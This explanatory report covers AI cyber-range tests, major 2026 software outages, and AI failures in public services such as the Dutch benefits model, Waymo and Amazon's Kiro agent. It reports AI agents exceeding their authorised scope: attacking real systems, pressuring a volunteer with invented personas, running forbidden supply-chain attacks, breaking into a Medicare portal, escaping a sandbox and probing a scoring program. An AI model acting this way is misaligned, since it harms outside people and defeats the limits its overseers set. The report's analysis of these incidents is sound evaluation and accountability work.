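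Another security company, Frenos, gave ten models information about industrial systems, including water and power, and asked them for attack plans. The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* gives full success rates of 17.9% to 31.9% for the top three. Frenos acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Such plans may look workable to a grader but fail at a plant, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

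### A network with no planted route

AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", imitates the IT network of a fictional research company, despite its name. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range is better protected than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models released that year, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. The counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened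 cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is much firmer evidence than the scores from May. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

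Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched or responded. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details. Internet access was off in all the runs.

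The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, since a larger budget, better tools or human guidance might improve their performance. But the test had no defenders, so the results don't establish a minimum success rate against a defended company. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly said the result was no proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British enterprise networks by themselves.

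Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the "elite" class. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of tests with eight simulated company networks and 156 internal computers, and reports that current systems complete "a non-trivial fraction" of its tasks.

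Real networks can be weaker than a test range that experts have spent months securing. When AISI had models examine its own live systems, several found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed. AISI has since fixed them. In some of those tests, the models were given source code, which an outside attacker may not have.

### Agents that went beyond their task

Testers can also use a range to check whether an agent attacks only what its operator has authorised. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes tried a prohibited or out-of-scope action during cyber evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

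Later that month, agents in an AISI test took such actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
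|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs influenced one another, so these shares are not reliable failure rates. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one connected line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

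AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. Those prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

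AISI had not told these agents to avoid deceiving people. Ordinary scanning programs do not need that instruction, and it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training, which is meant to keep their behaviour within acceptable limits, needed it.

In September AISI reported a follow-up test, run in a simulation without internet access and again with the cyber classifiers off. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to permit only listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

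Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An operator that relies on an agent to ask before acting would therefore need to ensure that a person answers.

The 29.2% applies to a situation that AISI designed to bring out this behaviour. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that the agent began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Signs that its surroundings were simulated may also have changed its behaviour, which AISI regards as the main limitation. OpenAI's own test gave almost the opposite ranking. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the company reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be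 correct, because an agent may respect a boundary in one kind of task and cross it in another. Neither result helps much to predict what the same agent would do on a railway's maintenance network. Agents in other companies' tests have also reached real organisations' systems.

### Defenders, machinery and engineering knowledge

The lack of human defenders in a test matters most when the attack is slow. If a security team had a hypothetical 10% chance each hour of detecting and stopping an intruder, an attack would escape about 97% of the time if it lasted 16 minutes, about 20% if it lasted 15.4 hours, and about 1% if it lasted 42.6 hours. A noisy attack would be easier to detect, but the example shows why faster models could make the same security team less effective.

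Cyber exercises for people already include live defenders. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices, which 16 teams were to defend against live attack. AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

Real plants also contain a mix of old and new equipment that a range may not reproduce. Thapa and colleagues note that security research often assumes a controlled test environment, whereas infrastructure has to run continuously and allows little time for testing. Unfamiliar equipment could stop an attacker, but it could also make a failed attack dangerous. Yeniçağ notes that industrial control systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attempt can halt operations. A range would score that attempt as a failure even though customers would lose their water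 or power.

Simulated networks also leave out physical protections. For example, a mechanical device can shut off a turbine's steam if the turbine spins too fast, whatever the control software commands. The local setting that blocked the motor start in Booz Allen's laboratory was a small example of how equipment can limit what a successful intruder can do.

An attacker with full control of a machine still needs to know how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this engineering knowledge is scarcer than the ability to send a command to a controller. Neither moving a robotic arm safely nor taking over an office network requires this knowledge.

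It is unclear how much of this knowledge models already have. In Booz Allen's tests, a model identified a protective relay, which disconnects equipment during an electrical fault, as critical to safety without any engineering documents. However, the missing steps in Frenos's attack plans suggest that models lack some of this knowledge. Recognising an important device is also much easier than predicting how a whole plant will respond when that device stops working, and an operator's own engineers may need years at a site to learn to predict this.

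## Reports of ordinary software failures in public systems

Ordinary software failures, with no attacker or faulty AI model involved, caused some of the largest recent disruptions to public services. Reports on these failures are a useful comparison for failures of AI because they cover real services and the people who depended on them, which laboratory tests leave out. Like the incident registers, they are poor evidence of how often failures happen. The organisation that failed often writes the report, and may have reasons to blame somebody else.

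### One server out of eight

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, set out the causes in an order against the firm in October 2013.

Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that ran the program, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the eighth server the setting still switched it on.

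Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once they added up to the amount the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped at that amount. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the firm didn't treat such emails as alerts. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a sudden failure, but it works only if the older version is safe.

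### A file with 21 fields

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour, and on 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

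In its root cause analysis that August, CrowdStrike reported that this type of file had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's checking tool had wrongly passed the file. Falcon uses machine learning to recognise malicious software, but this fault was in hand-written code.

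CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, an insurance firm that specialises in cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

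The company had sent the file to customers everywhere at about the same time. Sending it to 1% of them first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes and spared most of the others.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft gradually released a faulty fix for the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365 services such as email, but the gradual release didn't reveal the problem. The fix was rolled out worldwide over several weeks from July 2026 and caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months, according to NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July*.

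The defect involved lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data, while other tasks wait. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them may have to wait, which probably explains why the defect was worse on newer machines. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker hardware.

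Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams had moved to the gateway that also handled email, and North America was at its busiest. The company considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. About 14% of capacity was out of service, which Microsoft's preliminary account attributed to an unrelated issue from the day before and the final report attributes to planned maintenance.

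When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to other servers, which normally keeps the service running. But if 14% of the servers are missing, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic, and if 80% are missing, each carries five times as much. The redirected traffic therefore set off the same defect on server after server. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of regional units to contain such a failure, but a separate problem stopped this protection from working.

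The defect affected servers across the fleet in less than two hours. At the worst point, more than 80% of servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which draws on the final report. Because this figure covers only North America, the worldwide share may have been lower than early reports suggested.

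The outage began at 16:20 UTC, and Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* describes internal memos, obtained by Reuters, in which a Microsoft executive said engineers had exchanged over 11,000 messages in 11 chats. The engineers struggled to understand what was happening because diagnostic information was scattered across several systems.

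Repair took even longer because Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly reverse a change that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the correction, restart it again and put it back. Some servers failed again as soon as they returned because so many requests were waiting. The correction was running on some servers by 07:20 the next morning, and the outage ended at 16:10, almost 24 hours after it began.

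Email queued during the outage arrived later, and Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. But hundreds of British hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services had problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. These reports show that care was delayed, but not whether any patient became sicker or died as a result.

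IBTimes Australia also cites an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, that the outage cost about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. The figure is plausible for a lost working day, since many users could do other work, but any such estimate depends heavily on how much of the delayed work they later caught up on.

### A router in Arkansas

About four hours after Microsoft's outage ended, a separate failure disrupted US air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs that service over a network owned by its contractor L3Harris. L3Harris was replacing the network's old copper lines and routers, the devices that direct messages. The old routers dated from 2001 and were due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

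An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, on the second attempt. The main fibre-optic line had a fault, unknown to the technician, that kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line.

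The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its old equipment became unstable. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 pm. Some radar and radio channels kept working, so controllers could still land the aircraft already in the air.

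L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. The FAA then switched off the same broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of them. The Korea Times gives a figure of more than 18,000, presumably because it includes later days.

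Engineers found the source of the flood within hours, but the companies and the FAA still disagreed about its cause almost three weeks later. Bedford blamed a bad installation that exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. It did not name the manufacturer, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, said that its device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked it for an update.

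These explanations may all be partly true, but none of the speakers is neutral. The two companies have reputations and contracts to protect, and the government was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The FAA was still evaluating its root-cause analysis when Bedford described it, so his account may change.

Officials also said that technicians had installed these devices at least 68 times before without problems. By the formula for failure-free testing, 68 independent successes show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 4.4% of installations go wrong. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so that record was compatible with almost 160 bad installations. The FAA had introduced procedures for network changes after a similar router failure in 2009, but Bedford told Congress he didn't think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's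 *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

### The dispute over AI and hurried patches

JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the US National Security Agency also had failures within a week of Microsoft's. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all chance, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail.

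IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI tools had not caused its outage, and that Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the FAA's. These denials are fairly strong evidence that no AI system malfunctioned in either case, since the published technical accounts explain the failures without any AI fault.

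Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had a less direct role in US tech outages. He argued that AI was finding software flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to fix them, sometimes installing several updates at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports Warner's argument from the Financial Times.

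The idea is plausible because any security fix (patch) can break something. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. If each fix independently had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an outage at an organisation that installed it, the chance of at least one outage there would be about 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400.

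Those counts are rough. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new Microsoft flaws in July, excluded about 480 others in browser software, and found no obvious way to count them all. Even an exact count would show only that the danger had grown. Blaming hurried patching for a particular outage would also require evidence that a patch caused it.

Of these failures, the NSA's outage has the closest link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said someone had used AI to discover the flaw the month before. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. Both statements may be correct, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said only that she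 suspected multiple patches were responsible.

| Outage | Explanation from the organisation | Evidence that flaws found by AI played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect in a July fix | Timing only |
| FAA | A router installation | None |
| NSA | Routine maintenance | Clayton's statement |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software problem | An unverified press report about Wall Street |
| Apple | An internal update | None |

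The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed sources, reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI were overwhelming their systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

Microsoft introduced its defect in what it described as a fix for its gateway servers, in a month with a record number of security patches, but it didn't say that the fix closed a security hole. In an early statement, the company instead attributed the problem to a network capacity upgrade. The defect had been in place for more than three months, so haste in November could not have introduced it, although haste in July might have. In the FAA's case, L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was about to go out of service, which was unrelated to patching.

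The cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause. After email and air travel failed on consecutive days, reporters had good reason to look for more failures, and they included a problem at United that delayed about 150 flights in the same story. Some commentators pointed to staff cuts at several of the organisations, but Reuters found no evidence that the cuts caused the disruptions.

An independent investigator could compare the cases, but the US government had nobody doing so. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Even when it had members, it never reviewed an accidental outage. Warner said that investigators still needed to "get to the bottom of these incidents".

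His warning about haste may matter more for future outages. According to the memos described by Business Today, Microsoft wants to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, whereas an earlier fix took five to six days. Faster patching gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it also leaves less time to notice a faulty fix.

### Horizon's false shortfalls

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999. Horizon kept running while it produced wrong figures, so its failures were less obvious than an outage. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as their own businesses, were liable for any gap between the cash Horizon showed they should have and the cash they had.

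In one case in Scotland in 2015, the Horizon screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording £8,000 in cash for a small branch. She pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. Its records then showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short although nobody had taken anything.

The Post Office often treated unexplained shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The best evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's error records, which sub-postmasters could not see.

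In July 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which described how people had gone to prison, lost their homes and savings, and become seriously ill. Williams found that at least 59 people had considered suicide, and that there was a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of Horizon. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data were always accurate.

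A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of related convictions. The bugs produced the wrong figures, but the convictions also depended on people trusting those figures over the sub-postmasters' denials. A predictive model that wrongly flags someone for fraud could do similar harm if officials trusted it in the same way.

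### Finding the fault and undoing the harm

Many of the faults caused no trouble until other conditions changed, so a long period without failures was poor evidence that the software was sound.

| Case | Hidden fault | Time hidden | Time until the failure stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | An old function that had lost its count | About 7 years | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | 20 values for 21 fields | About 5 months | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, but days to repair many computers |
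| Microsoft 365 | Too many tasks waiting for a lock | Over 3 months | Almost 24 hours |
| FAA | Still in dispute | Unknown | Under 5 hours |
| Horizon | Several accounting bugs | Years, in some cases | About 20 years until the High Court ruling |

Investigators could eventually identify the faulty part and the conditions that triggered it in the Knight, CrowdStrike and Microsoft failures, which is often impossible with a large AI model. This also made the failures easier to reproduce. A CrowdStrike engineer could crash a spare computer by loading the bad file. Reproducing Microsoft's failure would require newer servers under heavy load. The FAA was examining its routers in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida.

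Engineers could also reverse the software changes, though Knight reversed the wrong one first. Correcting the software did not recover Knight's money or the years sub-postmasters had spent in prison. The harm depended more on how many people relied on the system, and how soon somebody with the power to stop it accepted that it was wrong, than on how complicated the fault was. At the Post Office, that acceptance took about two decades, even though Fujitsu's engineers could read the code.

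## Reports of AI failures in public systems

Ordinary mistakes in design, access rights or law played a large part in most of the best-known AI failures in public services. Investigators have to work out what the AI did and why nothing stopped it from causing harm. The public record usually explains the second better, because outsiders can read a law or a company's procedures but can't examine the model. Most of the details come from the companies and governments involved, which sometimes dispute whether AI was to blame.

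### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim back part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority pays them in advance. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded tougher checks. From that year, the tax authority used a model to help decide which childcare claims to examine.

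The model had learned from officials' past decisions. It gave each new claim a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For a time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million for this and related violations. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials got no explanation of why a claim had a high score.

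A model of this kind can also reproduce bias in officials' past choices about which claims to check. Suppose two groups of parents each submit 10,000 claims, and 5% of the claims in each group contain errors. Officials check 1,000 claims from the first group and find 50 errors, then check 4,000 from the second and find 200. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the model learns that the second group makes four times as many errors. It isn't clear how much this happened in the Dutch case.

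The model only helped choose whom to check. The amount a parent then had to repay depended on the law, which the tax authority interpreted very harshly. If a parent received €12,000 in a year and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill herself, but could prove that she had paid only €900, the tax authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Under a rule that recovered only the unproven amount, she would have owed €100, even if the same model had given her the same score.

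Officials made things worse by recording many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. They also pursued families for reasons unrelated to the model. In 2014, for example, the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families after an anti-fraud team suspected the childminding agency they used.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of those families, was among the first to notice that something was wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws later exposed the scale of the problem with help from members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

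The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. It is unclear how many of them came under suspicion because of the model, so its share of the harm is unknown. The model was probably one of several ways of selecting parents for a process that treated small mistakes as fraud.

The scandal resembles the Post Office's use of Horizon, because officials in both cases trusted a computer's output over people's denials. But an accountant could show that a sub-postmaster's shortfall was wrong, whereas a risk score has no correct value for an individual parent. Even if a score of 0.9 meant that 90% of such claims contained an error, a parent could prove her claim correct without disproving the score, since one in ten such claims should be correct.

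### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

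Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some traffic lights were out by noon but that its cars' requests for help did not become unusually frequent until about 5 pm. Responses then took longer, and some cars remained stopped at junctions where the lights were out.

The trouble could start suddenly because a queue grows only when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 were available and each request took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. They could handle 60 a minute with little delay, but at 100 a minute the queue would grow by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A fleet of 829 cars would produce 100 requests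 a minute if each car made one about every eight minutes.

At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo that one of its stalled cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day wherever the power was back.

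The fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo recorded as needing outside help. Only some were at dark traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so they made fewer than one stop at a dark light for every four they crossed. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest match the count by SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, of 63 cars that people had to retrieve. The agency also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars.

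SFCTA reports that some of the stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. One was the substation fire, which had caused the power cut that disabled the taxi. The agency doesn't report any resulting injury or death.

Waymo gave a milder account. It told the commission about a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Its later filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but released it three weeks later.

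The cause of the delays is also slightly uncertain. Waymo attributed them to the number of requests, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and emphasises the danger of cars losing contact with their remote assistants. Hiring more assistants won't help in the next emergency if the cars can't reach them.

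According to Fortune, Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told reporters that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo's repairs fit that view. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, and it can mark a blackout region so that cars there send fewer requests. This should prevent another such queue, but cars will cross more dark junctions without anyone checking, so safety will depend more on the driving model.

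### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent made by Amazon, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the resources and settings a program needs to run), and the system was unavailable for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

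Amazon blames "user error". It says that the engineers were using a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that allowed more than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company also told reporters that AI's involvement was "a coincidence", according to The Decoder.

Amazon and the Financial Times mainly disagree about what caused the interruption. In its published rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon called the interruption brief, but the rebuttal gives no specific duration. The permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but would probably have tried something less drastic first.

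Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing how often agents and people with the same access make destructive mistakes would settle this. If people made one such mistake in 10,000 changes and agents made one in 1,000, the same misconfigured role would lead to ten times as many outages with agents, and calling the AI's part a coincidence would be misleading. If the rates were equal, Amazon would have a good case.

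Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. The public learned about it because four unnamed people spoke to the Financial Times, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One said engineers had let the agent act without intervention and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to an AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told reporters only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

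The interruption did little harm. It affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The company now requires a second person to review access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. This is a sensible safeguard whichever explanation is right, because a reviewer can catch a drastic change as well as an excessive permission.

### The Medicare statistics portal

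In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent on research questions, including one about public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

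Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through a public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. This description comes from OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

Part of the cause was an ordinary security flaw in the portal, which a human intruder could also have used. The other part was how the agent responded when it could not get the data. A hand-written program for collecting statistics would have recorded an error and perhaps tried again. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

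The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a public model would do the same. It is still good evidence that a test can affect a real service.

Services Australia did not notice the break-in, which OpenAI found while reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI had begun the review after a more serious incident in July. Most of the delay in telling the government came before OpenAI sent its email, and some came after.

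| Period in 2026 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI's security team found and documented the break-in | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI investigated before notifying Services Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI said it spent the time before notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the company's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

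OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The information the agent saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. The government has not published its full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so outsiders can't check most of these claims. It did publish the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and penalties for companies that don't report incidents quickly.

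Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email, but the monitoring evidently detected the access without preventing it.

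In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident prompted OpenAI's review and is the best-investigated case of agents leaving a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

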